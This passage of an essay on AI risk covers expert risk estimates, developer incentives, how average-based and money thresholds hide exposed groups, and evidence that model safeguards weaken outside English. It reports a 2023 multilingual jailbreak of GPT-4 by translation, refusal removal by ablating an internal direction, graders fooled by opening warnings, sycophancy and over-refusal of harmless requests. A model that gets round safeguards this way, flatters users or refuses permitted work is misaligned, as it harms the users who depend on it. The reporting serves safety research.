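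In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object that such questions hide how uncertain researchers are. They surveyed 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024 and asked what one thing worried them most. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, far fewer than named malicious use or misinformation. The other 97 per cent may still have thought extinction possible, since people can worry most about a harm that is more likely but less severe. The survey also predates two years of very rapid progress.

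The same researchers were more optimistic about AI overall than the public. Eighty-seven per cent thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57 per cent in a 2023 survey of the British public. Thirty-six per cent of the public thought AI could do people no good, but hardly any of the researchers did. The two groups largely agreed on the harms, and both ranked disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime highest. The people who build AI may therefore accept more risk mainly because they expect more benefit, and the researchers may be right to expect it. Many of the researchers also work with AI every day and have careers that depend on it.

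The leaders of the field give higher estimates of catastrophe than the typical researcher did in 2023:

- Amodei of Anthropic put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 per cent, as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In 2025 he told Axios that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly".
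- Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent.
- Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board the same week, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

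These figures concern different events and periods, so they can't be ranked. VandeHei and Allen (2026) note in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that critics also suspect the companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would shut out smaller rivals. Coxon's resignation counts against that, as does his statement that executives sounded more frightened in private. Samuel Marks, another research leader at Anthropic, wrote that more senior staff tended to be more concerned.

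In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) says he thinks such warnings are irresponsible. He argues that the year's mathematical breakthroughs do not show that AI can keep improving itself without human direction. Anthropic's prospectus gives some reason to doubt his view, because it describes models that write much of the company's code and increasingly carry out its research. If Klainerman is right, the developers overestimate the danger, and their caution may deprive people of benefits. If Hubinger is right, they are knowingly working on something with more than a one in ten chance of killing everyone.

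That second possibility suggests self-selection. People who find the risk intolerable tend to stay away from the work or leave it, as Coxon did. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 experts whether catastrophic risks from AI were overstated, with 5 meaning strong agreement. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 and people in industry 3.57. The size of the gap is unreliable because the sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of whom came through a single fellowship, and 18 people from industry. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk also shows how selection affects such answers. Before the event, its median estimate of the probability of catastrophe was around 50 per cent, ten times that of the researchers surveyed in 2023.

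At the leading companies, decision-makers seem to be selected less for what they believe about the risk than for their willingness to go ahead. Amodei's estimate is high, but he still thinks the technology is worth building. Selection can also happen between companies. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, warns of a winner's curse among AI developers, as in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize's value. If ten companies consider a project that is too dangerous, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The risk to those exposed therefore depends on the most optimistic judgement, even if the average one is sound.

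Finally, the developers want to beat their rivals. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to build better AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that AI building better AI might raise the risk of humans losing control. A race makes caution more expensive. In the model, the harm a developer accepted would double if every million dollars it spent on safety also lost it a million in sales to faster rivals.

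In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Each may sincerely want everyone to slow down but be unwilling to do so alone. National governments can be in the same position. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of national security practitioners, 61 per cent thought the risk of an AI catastrophe had already reached the level at which they would stop pushing for American leadership.

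### Companies that were stricter than expected

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American government use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated Anthropic a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September.

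The people exposed to such weapons would probably live mostly abroad and have almost no way to make Anthropic pay, while the customer was one of the largest in the world. Under the model, liability and sales alone would lead the company to accept the contract. The refusal may have helped with recruitment, since many AI researchers dislike military work. But Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors of serious damage to its reputation and of customers delaying or cancelling purchases. Amodei has written, in a passage quoted by Lockwood, that a credible danger is enough for Anthropic to pay "quite significant costs", and in this case it did.

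OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's delay in training its next model are weaker counterexamples, since neither clearly went against the company's commercial interest. However, Anthropic's delay came only a month after Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the company would not slow down on its own.

Conscience may plausibly have given these companies a higher internalised share than their legal position suggests, which would reconcile their strict decisions with the model. But if every strict decision counts as proof of a high share, no decision could count against the model. A fairer test would estimate the share beforehand, from court awards, revenue and press coverage in each country, and then compare how the same company treats different markets, since its managers' conscience and technology are the same in all of them. If the estimated share is lower for Hausa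 speakers, but the company spends as much on a Hausa filter as on an English one that prevents the same amount of harm, the model is wrong about that company.

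## How averages and money values hide who is exposed

Many safety targets use a single figure for everyone, and a product can meet such a target while exposing a small group to far more risk than that figure. Checking whether a developer protects Hausa speakers as well as English speakers, for example, requires a separate figure for each group.

Suppose a developer promises that no more than 2 per cent of its medical chatbot's answers will be dangerous. In well-tested languages, which account for 95 per cent of answers, 1 per cent are dangerous. In less-tested languages, which account for the other 5 per cent, 12 per cent are dangerous. The average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 12 = 1.55 per cent, so the chatbot meets the limit. But speakers of the less-tested languages face six times the promised maximum rate, and they receive 39 per cent of all the dangerous answers.

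The smaller the group, the less a ceiling on the average rate of dangerous answers protects it. If everyone else received dangerous answers 1 per cent of the time, a group with 5 per cent of use could receive them 21 per cent of the time before the average reached 2 per cent. If the group had only 1 per cent of use, every answer it received could be dangerous and the average would still be 1.99 per cent.

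A developer who watches only the average also has little reason to start where failures are most common. Cutting the majority's failure rate from 1 to 0.9 per cent lowers the average as much as cutting the minority's from 12 to 10.1 per cent. The average can even improve without the chatbot becoming any safer. If many of the minority stop using it and their share of use falls to 2 per cent, the average drops to 1.22 per cent.

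A separate ceiling for each group would reveal the problem, but the developer might respond by withdrawing the chatbot from the minority. That would protect people who can see a doctor instead but could harm those who can't.

### Pulse oximeters

The pulse oximeter is a well-studied case of this kind in medicine. It is a clip, usually worn on a finger, that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Nurses and doctors use it to decide who needs oxygen. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and many oximeters read too high on dark skin, which can make a patient in danger look safe.

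A blood sample from an artery gives the true oxygen level. At one American hospital in 2020, oximeters sometimes showed 92 to 96 per cent when the true level was below 88 per cent, which is dangerously low. This happened in 11.7 per cent of those readings from Black patients and 3.6 per cent of those from white patients. In older records from intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0 and 6.2 per cent. Pooling the two groups in those older records gives 7.3 per cent, because fewer than a tenth of the measurements came from Black patients. The pooled figure is about one percentage point too high for white patients and almost ten too low for Black patients.

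Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five models that England's National Health Service had lent to Covid patients at home. They measured the skin tone of 903 intensive care patients with an optical instrument rather than using recorded ethnicity. On average, the devices read only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on darker skin. But when a patient's true oxygen level was 92 per cent or less, the devices were 2.3 to 7.1 times as likely to show more than 94 per cent if the patient had darker skin. The worst device did so in 62 per cent of these measurements on darker skin.

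A small average difference can have this effect because patients act on a cut-off. The health service told people at home to seek help at an oxygen reading of 94 or below, so a reading one point too high could keep someone at home who should have called a doctor. All five models also read too high when oxygen was low and too low when it was high, so the errors partly cancelled out in the average. The patients in the study were on ventilators, so the gap may differ in people well enough to be at home.

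Lighter-skinned patients had more false alarms. Lowering every reading by a point would catch more of the missed cases but also send more healthy people to hospital. A better device would therefore help more than a new cut-off.

The usual accuracy test makes the gap harder to see. Testers square each error, average the squares and take the square root. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks for a result below 3 percentage points. If 85 per cent of readings come from light-skinned volunteers, with a typical error of 2 points, and 15 per cent from dark-skinned volunteers, with a typical error of 6, the result is √(0.85 × 4 + 0.15 × 36), or 2.97, and the device passes. Squaring also removes the direction of the error, so a dangerously high reading counts the same as one that is too low by the same amount.

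In 2013 the FDA recommended, but did not require, that at least 15 per cent of the volunteers in oximeter tests have dark skin. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University later searched the FDA's published summaries of approved oximeters for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Only a quarter of the summaries since 2016 contained any of them, according to Sleep Review, a trade magazine. Some manufacturers may have tested a mixed group without mentioning it.

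FDA's draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) keeps the overall test and adds limits on the difference between groups. Manufacturers would test at least 150 people, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone bands. The average error would have to differ between bands by less than 1.5 points at oxygen levels above 85 per cent, and by less than 3.5 points at lower levels.

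The new limits are a clear improvement, but they still apply to average errors. A device that read 0.6 points higher on dark skin would be well within them, yet every model Martin and colleagues tested missed low oxygen at least 2.3 times as often in darker-skinned patients. A limit on missed cases in each group would address the danger more directly.

The draft is also not binding, and it has not been finalized. The FDA warned the public about the effect of skin pigmentation on readings in 2021 and consulted expert panels in 2022 and 2024, according to its web page *Pulse Oximeters*. In October 2026, the final version was only a second-tier priority for the coming year, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

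The number of people harmed by the gap is uncertain. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, a systematic review, found errors linked to ethnicity in 17 of 18 studies of past patients. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, which combined results from many studies, found the evidence on differences in clinical harm too weak for firm conclusions. But patients with undetected low oxygen fairly consistently had worse outcomes than those without it. An oximeter that reads slightly high is much better than none, so a test that drove cheap models off the market could do more harm than the error it was meant to correct.

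### A billion dollars of damage

A threshold in money can also favour one group over another, even if everyone agrees on the facts. OpenAI counts a billion dollars of property damage or losses from a single incident as severe harm. If a cyberattack on a dam flooded a town where houses cost 400,000 dollars each, the damage would reach that threshold once 2,500 houses were destroyed. If houses cost 20,000 dollars each, it would take 50,000 houses. With five people to a house, 250,000 people could lose their homes before the damage reached the threshold.

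OpenAI's threshold for deaths has no such bias, because more than 50 deaths count as severe harm wherever they happen. Many disasters that destroy 50,000 homes would also kill more than 50 people and so count as severe. The bias remains for harm that ruins people without killing them, such as the loss of savings, crops or work.

Some analysts convert deaths into money too, and adjust the conversion for income. Few poor countries have their own studies of the value of a statistical life, so analysts often begin with an American figure and scale it:

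*V* = *V*₀ × (*y*/*y*₀)^*e*

Here *V*₀ is the American value, *y* and *y*₀ are average incomes in the two countries, and *e* is the income elasticity, the percentage by which the value rises when income rises by 1 per cent. The table uses a *V*₀ of 10 million dollars and a country whose average income is a fortieth of America's.

| Income elasticity | Value of a statistical life | Deaths that count as $1 billion |
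|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | 100 |
| 0.5 | $1.6 million | about 630 |
| 1 | $250,000 | 4,000 |
| 1.5 | $40,000 | about 25,000 |

Economists disagree about the elasticity, but many use a figure of 1 or more for poor countries. In the 1990s, a UN climate panel report included estimates that valued deaths in poor countries much lower than deaths in rich ones, and delegates from developing countries objected strongly. A 1991 World Bank memo used similar reasoning to argue for moving polluting industry to poorer countries.

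Economists defend the value by saying that it describes how people would spend their own money. At 250,000 dollars a life, removing a 1 in 100,000 risk of death is worth 2.50 dollars to each person. If a safeguard that removes this risk costs 20 dollars a person, each death prevented costs 2 million dollars. A government that required the safeguard in a poor country, and charged the people it protected, would take money they needed for food and medicine. If mosquito nets save a life for 5,000 dollars, the same 2 million could save 400 lives. Outsiders who applied the American value would be imposing more caution than people want.

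One objection is that poor people offer less for safety because they have less money, though they may want to live just as much. Economists can correct for this by giving more weight to a poor person's dollar. On a common assumption, a dollar matters 40 times as much to someone with a fortieth of the income. The 2.50 dollars then counts as 100 dollars, which is what the same reduction in risk is worth to an American whose life is valued at 10 million dollars.

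The effect of this correction depends on who pays for the safeguard. If the exposed people pay the 20 dollars themselves, the cost must also be multiplied by 40, which makes it 800 against a benefit of 100, and the safeguard still isn't worth buying. If shareholders with American incomes pay, the cost stays at 20 and the safeguard is well worth it. The economists' defence is therefore strong for a government spending its own citizens' money, but weak for a foreign developer, which won't spend what it saves by omitting the safeguard on mosquito nets.

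Governments usually use one value within their own borders. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, valued preventing a death at about £1 million. It took the figure from appraisals of new roads and considered higher values appropriate for risks that people particularly dislike, but it did not use a lower figure for poorer towns. British taxpayers share a budget with each other but not with Nigerians, as a defender of scaling could point out. That explains why each country might choose its own figure, but it does not give a company in a third country a reason to apply the lower one to people it puts at risk.

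### Harm counted one incident at a time

A chatbot that gave one fatal answer a day, each to a person in a different town, would kill 365 people a year. No single event would kill more than one person, so OpenAI's threshold of more than 50 deaths from a single incident would probably never apply. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, also counts by single incident, though it includes serious injuries as well as deaths. One could argue that all 365 deaths are one incident if a single fault in the model caused them, and OpenAI's definition does not settle the question.

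Financial harm can be scattered in the same way. If fraudsters used a model to take 200 dollars from each of ten million people, the total would be 2 billion dollars, and many victims could lose more than a month's income. But each theft would be a small incident. Counting only large incidents would also miss most road deaths, because traffic kills about 1.2 million people a year worldwide but very few crashes kill more than 50.

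OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a higher bar of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It gives the closest attention only to dangers that existing tools do not already make possible and whose harm is immediate or impossible to remedy. Bad medical advice would fail both tests, since people could find it long before chatbots and a company can correct a faulty model.

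These policies concentrate on catastrophe because a company can learn from scattered harms and fix the cause, but may not get the chance to do so after an engineered pandemic. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms.

That work includes rules for customers, safety training and monitoring. OpenAI has a separate plan for responding to a wider range of safety incidents, which its staff may hear about from users' complaints, employees, regulators or the press. In 2025 its usage policies banned tailored medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. Anthropic's usage policy that year required businesses offering health advice to consumers to have a qualified person review it.

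Such rules can prevent many of the 365 deaths, but they govern how people use a model and set no limit on the total harm. They also depend on somebody noticing a pattern. Doctors in a country with good death records might connect 20 similar poisonings, but where many people die at home without a recorded cause, the deaths may look unrelated.

### Limits for the most exposed person

Britain's nuclear and industrial regulators first consider the person at greatest risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) describes an "equity-based" principle that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. In practice, this often means setting a maximum risk for any individual. A risk that an operator cannot bring below that limit is unacceptable "whatever the benefits".

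The limits followed the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the English coast. The inquiry's inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that HSE publish its thinking on risk, and HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the current figures for the public. A yearly risk of death from a nuclear plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For workers, the ceiling is 1 in 1,000.

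Between the two public limits, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means adopting every safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a plant exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a risk of 1 in 20,000 a year, and a new barrier would halve it. The barrier would prevent 0.025 expected deaths a year, worth £25,000 at HSE's 2001 value. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the barrier if it cost more than that. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) takes a factor of ten as the starting point for high risks, so the operator might have to spend up to £250,000 a year. Above the upper limit, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites such as chemical plants, says operators must act "almost irrespective of cost".

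ONR applies the individual limits to a hypothetical person, such as someone living on the site boundary whose habits bring them the most radiation, so averaging over the nearest city would not change the result. The medical chatbot with a million users and one expected death a year has an average risk of 1 in a million, on the edge of what British regulators find broadly acceptable. If the whole risk falls on 5,000 speakers of one language, each of them faces a risk of 1 in 5,000, which is twice the ceiling, and the benefits to the other 995,000 users would not make that acceptable.

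The same ceiling could be a mistake if those 5,000 people had no doctor. If the chatbot prevented three deaths a year among them and caused one, a ban would result in two more deaths a year. The British limits are meant for dangers that industry creates for workers and neighbours. Patients often accept operations with a risk far above 1 in 10,000 because their illness is more dangerous. If a product also protects the people it endangers, a regulator would have to compare their risk with and without it.

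A limit on individual risk also doesn't restrict how many people are exposed. If 60 million people each faced a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, about 600 would die every year, although nobody's risk came near the limit. A single explosion could kill thousands of people whose individual risks were all tiny. British regulators therefore assess large accidents separately. HSE treats an industrial accident that would kill 50 or more people as intolerable if it is expected to happen more often than once in 5,000 years. ONR has a target for accidents that could kill 100 or more, including deaths long afterwards from causes such as cancer.

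A plant has to satisfy tests of both individual and societal risk. EDF's *Review of PSA results*, part of the safety report for a new reactor design, compares the calculated risks with targets for each. Burnup and Smith, two risk consultants, point out that HSE defines clear boundaries for individual risk but offers only guidance on risk to groups.

Public concern about an accident also depends on more than the number of deaths. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for companies offering such activities, although the historical risk was low. HSE says this was because society expects a very high standard of care from organisations that take young people on adventures. A purely numerical limit would not have reflected that expectation. Some American rules do include a similar concern. Koessler and colleagues note that oil and gas facilities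 must meet stricter limits for people in schools, hospitals and prisons.

Other nuclear limits apply to the reactor and don't account for the people around it. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, report that American operators must keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year. That limit is the same in a desert as beside a city, much as an AI developer's capability threshold is the same wherever the people its model might harm live. Behrens and Özcan also say that British nuclear regulation relies more on case-by-case judgement than on numerical thresholds, so the quality of protection depends heavily on the inspectors.

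The British limit on risk to the public applies to each plant separately. Someone living near ten plants, each with a risk of 1 in 20,000, would face a total risk of about 1 in 2,000, five times the limit for one plant. Regulators can handle this when the plants are few and in fixed places. They would find it harder when a person is exposed to dozens of AI models whose developers have never heard of one another.

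ONR does not use these numbers to judge protection against sabotage or theft. Engineers can estimate from experience how often a valve will fail, but an intelligent attacker looks for the weakest point and changes plans when a defence improves. For such threats, ONR relies on the government's assessment of likely attackers, the attractiveness and vulnerability of the target, and the possible consequences. Many of the worst dangers covered by frontier safety frameworks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, also involve a deliberate attacker.

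## Weaker AI safety outside English

The medical chatbot that gave more dangerous answers in less-tested languages was hypothetical, but real AI models also tend to be less safe outside English. The problem is usually worst in low-resource languages, which have little text and few labelled examples for training and testing AI. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' own association, cites evidence in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training can degrade when people write in another language or mix several. But the gap differs greatly between models, and some are least safe in English.

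### Training text and safety examples

Developers first train a language model on a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. Swahili, Yoruba and Burmese each make up less than 0.1 per cent of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. The training text therefore contains far fewer discussions of poisons, medicines or suicide in Yoruba than in English.

Before a language model reads text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into pieces. Tokenizers work best on languages with plenty of training text, so one may keep a common English word whole but split a Burmese one into many pieces. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that models behaved worse in languages whose words break into more pieces. Those languages also have less training text, so the splitting may not be the cause.

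Developers next train the model on examples of requests to refuse and requests to answer, mostly in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies chosen from about 1,500 and identifies the shortage of examples written by native speakers as one of the main causes of the gap. Simply translating English examples is a poor substitute. Researchers who built a moderation filter for Singapore found that crudely translated training data made the filter worse. Better examples can partly make up for having fewer of them, since 40,000 carefully filtered Hindi examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

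Local developers who train a foreign model on text in a new language can weaken its existing safeguards, even if all of that text is harmless.

### Recognising harm and answering anyway

A model that answers a dangerous question in Yoruba may not have detected the danger, or may have detected it and answered anyway. The reply looks the same in both cases, so Aziz, Hanif and Koto examined the models' internal workings in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026). They tested three small open models, whose weights anyone can download, in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9 per cent of harmful requests in ten languages with plenty of web text, 78.9 per cent in seven with a moderate amount, and 43.9 per cent in six low-resource languages. In the low-resource group, the models refused only about a tenth of harmless requests, so their refusals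 were not random.

As a model reads a request, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, *h*. Aziz and colleagues averaged these lists for harmful requests (*μ*₁) and for harmless ones (*μ*₀) in the ten well-resourced languages. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction:

*v* = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₀) / |*μ*₁ − *μ*₀|

The score *h* · *v* then measures how strongly a model represents a new request as harmful. In most of the languages, a harmful request picked at random had a better than 85 per cent chance of scoring higher than a harmless one, so the models usually detected harm even where they seldom refused. But harmful requests scored lower overall in low-resource languages, and fewer of them reached the level at which a model refuses.

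The researchers removed this direction from one model's calculations to test whether it affects refusals, and the model then refused almost no harmful requests in the well-resourced languages. Strengthening the direction restored many refusals in the low-resource languages, though some harmful requests still got an answer.

They then built a correction that strengthens the signal only when a request looks harmful, and tuned it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each language. It raised the difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points. If large commercial models fail in the same way, their developers could close part of the gap with a few dozen examples per language, so a shortage of data would be a weaker excuse. Outsiders cannot test this on commercial models without access to their weights.

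Some models can look safe because they fail to understand a request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested ten models with harmful requests in seven languages. When the smaller models replied without using outside software, few of their replies were harmful, but only 65.5 per cent of the replies in Lao and 54.1 per cent in Haitian Creole were refusals. Harm was rare partly because the models sometimes could not understand or answer the request. Such a model may become more dangerous as its Lao improves, unless its developer also improves its safety training.

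### Translated tests and unreliable graders

Developers can correct a weakness only if their tests find it. Tests in other languages are often translated from English, and Lemofouet and colleagues point out that translated tests miss harms specific to local life. In one study they describe, an open model told Hausa speakers that toxic local products were safe for people. A test translated from English would be unlikely to include questions about those products.

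Many languages had no safety test until recently. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) presents the first public one for Albanian, which has about 7.5 million speakers. It was released more than three years after ChatGPT launched. The test contains 2,951 prompts originally written in Albanian. They are all in the standard language, so the test may miss harm expressed in dialect or slang.

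In early 2025, a group of government AI safety institutes jointly tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise, which Singapore led with partners including Japan, Kenya and Britain. The partners translated more than 6,000 prompts on topics such as privacy, crime and intellectual property, and gave them to the models in ten languages: English, French, Mandarin, Cantonese, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. Human reviewers then judged whether each answer was acceptable.

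On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's were acceptable. Other languages tended to score slightly below English, and all stayed within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. Mandarin and Japanese also lagged, although plenty of text exists in both. On privacy, English scored about 8 percentage points below the best other language with one model and 14 with the other. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points on the same kind of harm, so a Swahili speaker's choice of model could matter more than the choice of language.

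The exercise also tested AI graders, which developers commonly use because people cannot read millions of answers. The AI grader disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of Japanese answers, 15.0 per cent of Telugu answers and 10.6 per cent of Mandarin ones, but on 5 per cent or less in four of the ten languages. Most often, the grader passed an answer because it opened with a warning, although the answer went on to supply the harmful information. These errors are about as large as the safety gap between languages, so a developer who relied on such a grader could miss a real gap or report a false one.

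Human reviewers also have difficulties. The Canadian team, which checked the Cantonese answers, found that a prompt about infringing the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* made no sense under Canadian law, because the copyright expired there in 2016. In most languages, few people checked the answers, and the results come from a single run.

The institutes were mainly trying out methods, and the two models are now old. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), their network has published three joint exercises, the last of which covered AI agents and came out in July 2025. Researchers looking for a later one found none, so the network has published no comparable test of the models people use today.

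### How large the gap is

In smaller studies, researchers have put harmful requests to models in several languages and counted the unsafe answers. *LSR* (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in English and four West African languages. The model refused about 90 per cent of harmful prompts in English, 55 per cent in Yoruba, 50 per cent in Igbo, 40 per cent in Hausa and 35 per cent in Igala, which has about two million speakers. Each language had only 14 prompts, so a single answer could change a rate by seven points.

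Small tests like this exaggerate the gap between the best and worst languages, because chance alone spreads the scores. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, simulated a system that makes mistakes 10 per cent of the time in each of ten languages. With 100 cases per language, the best and worst languages still appeared to differ by 9.2 points on average. The drop from 90 to 35 per cent is too large to be due to chance alone, but the ranking of Hausa above Igala means very little.

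*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, with 75 harmful prompts per language. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but gave 35 in 375 attempts (9.3 per cent) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. If the true English rate were also 9.3 per cent, the chance of no unsafe answers in 75 attempts would be 0.907⁷⁵, or about 1 in 1,500. However, one machine translated the prompts and another graded the answers, so errors by either could have affected the comparison.

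The ten models in the study of Lao and Haitian Creole included a newer and larger open model, Gemma-4-31B. Its rate of harmful direct answers varied by language, from a low of 1.7 per cent to a high of 24.5 per cent in Igbo.

Shah and colleagues studied a danger that arises in everyday conversation: sycophancy, or agreeing with users whether or not they are right. They tested six open models on 33 topics in 38 languages, more than 1.1 million cases in all. Each case paired a user's statement with two ready-made replies, one agreeing and one disagreeing or refusing. The models wrote nothing. The researchers calculated how likely each model was to produce each reply, using the average over its *N* pieces of text:

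*S* = (1/*N*) × Σ log *P*(piece | everything before it)

They counted a case as sycophantic if the agreeing reply had the higher *S*. All six models were sycophantic more often in five languages that are almost absent from their safety training, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in 19 well-resourced ones. The difference ranged from 11.1 percentage points for Llama 3.1 to 36.4 for Sarvam-M, an Indian model. But Sarvam-M was slightly less sycophantic in a middle group of 14 languages, including Hindi and Tamil, than in the well-resourced ones, probably because its developer had trained it for Indian languages. Evidently a developer can remove the gap, but only in the languages it targets.

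The models were no more careful on dangerous topics. Qwen 2.5's gap was 18.2 points on neutral topics such as entertainment and 19.8 points on dangerous ones such as illegal activities and drugs. Several models preferred the agreeing reply in more than 70 per cent of dangerous cases in the least-served languages.

This method avoids marking a model down for bad grammar, but it does not show what the model would have written. A model that understood nothing would also have to prefer one of the replies, perhaps the one that repeated more of the user's words. The results are good evidence that the models' preferences become unreliable in these languages, but weaker evidence that a model would fluently endorse a dangerous idea to a Khmer speaker.

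Commercial models may also defer more in some languages. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026) reports that, in research Anthropic published in July 2026, Claude tended to defer to users in Arabic and to challenge their assumptions in English and Russian. This difference in manner does not necessarily make the answers less safe.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

The best evidence that safety is not always weaker outside English comes from commercial models. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek on 315 harmful prompts, each in ten languages. They ran most models at several settings, for a total of 61 configurations, and collected 1.9 million answers. OpenAI's models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, but 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English.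 xAI's Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0 per cent of the English prompts and 12.3 per cent of the Bengali ones.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok had failed to understand the other languages, and found signs of this in only 2.2 per cent of its answers. Poor translation also explained little of the overall pattern, although a few garbled prompts produced extreme results. The reversal depends heavily on two developers, since all 16 Grok configurations and all four DeepSeek ones were among the 22. The reversal shows that weaker safety in other languages is not inevitable, but Bengali speakers gain little if it only reflects weaker safety in English.

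Models also gave less consistent answers in low-resource languages. When the researchers repeated a question, a model was more likely to refuse one time and comply the next. Testers who ask each question once can therefore miss an unsafe answer that a persistent user will get.

The gap has probably narrowed since 2023, when researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards in most attempts by translating harmful requests into low-resource languages. Models now understand these languages better. In Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, four Claude models' test scores in Yoruba range from 87.0 per cent of their English scores for the weakest model to 98.5 per cent for the strongest. These scores measure general ability, though, and Aziz and colleagues' results show that a model can understand a harmful request and still answer it.

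Developers publish less about safety by language. *Section 8*, an outside summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives one such result from April 2026. The model responded harmlessly to 97.84 per cent of requests that broke Anthropic's rules and refused only 0.06 per cent of legitimate ones. Results for the harmful requests differed minimally across seven major languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian). The summaries Anthropic (2026) published in the autumn for its Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 models give no safety results by language.

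The safety gap between major languages may now be small for the most advanced commercial models. For Hausa, Igbo or Khmer, most measurements come from open or older models, and those measurements still show large gaps. These studies do not establish whether a Hausa speaker using the newest Claude or GPT model is well protected.

### Safety cost

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless questions or answer them badly. For example, a model may react to the word "kill" and refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a Python process, which means to stop a running program. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) measured how this loss of usefulness varies by language.

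They took four open models and compared each with a copy from which someone had removed the tendency to refuse, using a direction like the one Aziz and colleagues studied. Both versions answered 300 harmless questions that sound dangerous, in English and in translations into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. An AI judge, GPT-5-mini, decided which answer was more helpful. The safety cost in language *L* is the share of these contests won by the version without safety training, with ties split between the two:

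Cost(*L*) = *P*(version without safety training judged more helpful | *L*)

The table gives the English figure for each model and then the difference from English, in percentage points, for each of the other languages.

| | Llama 3.3 (70B) | Qwen2.5 (72B) | Gemma 3 (27B) | Qwen3 (32B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English safety cost | 50.1% | 28.4% | 17.5% | 57.4% |
| Chinese | −6.0 | +5.6 | +16.1 | −1.8 |
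| Vietnamese | +1.8 | +11.6 | +20.1 | −10.4 |
| Arabic | +4.6 | +12.9 | +19.3 | −13.3 |
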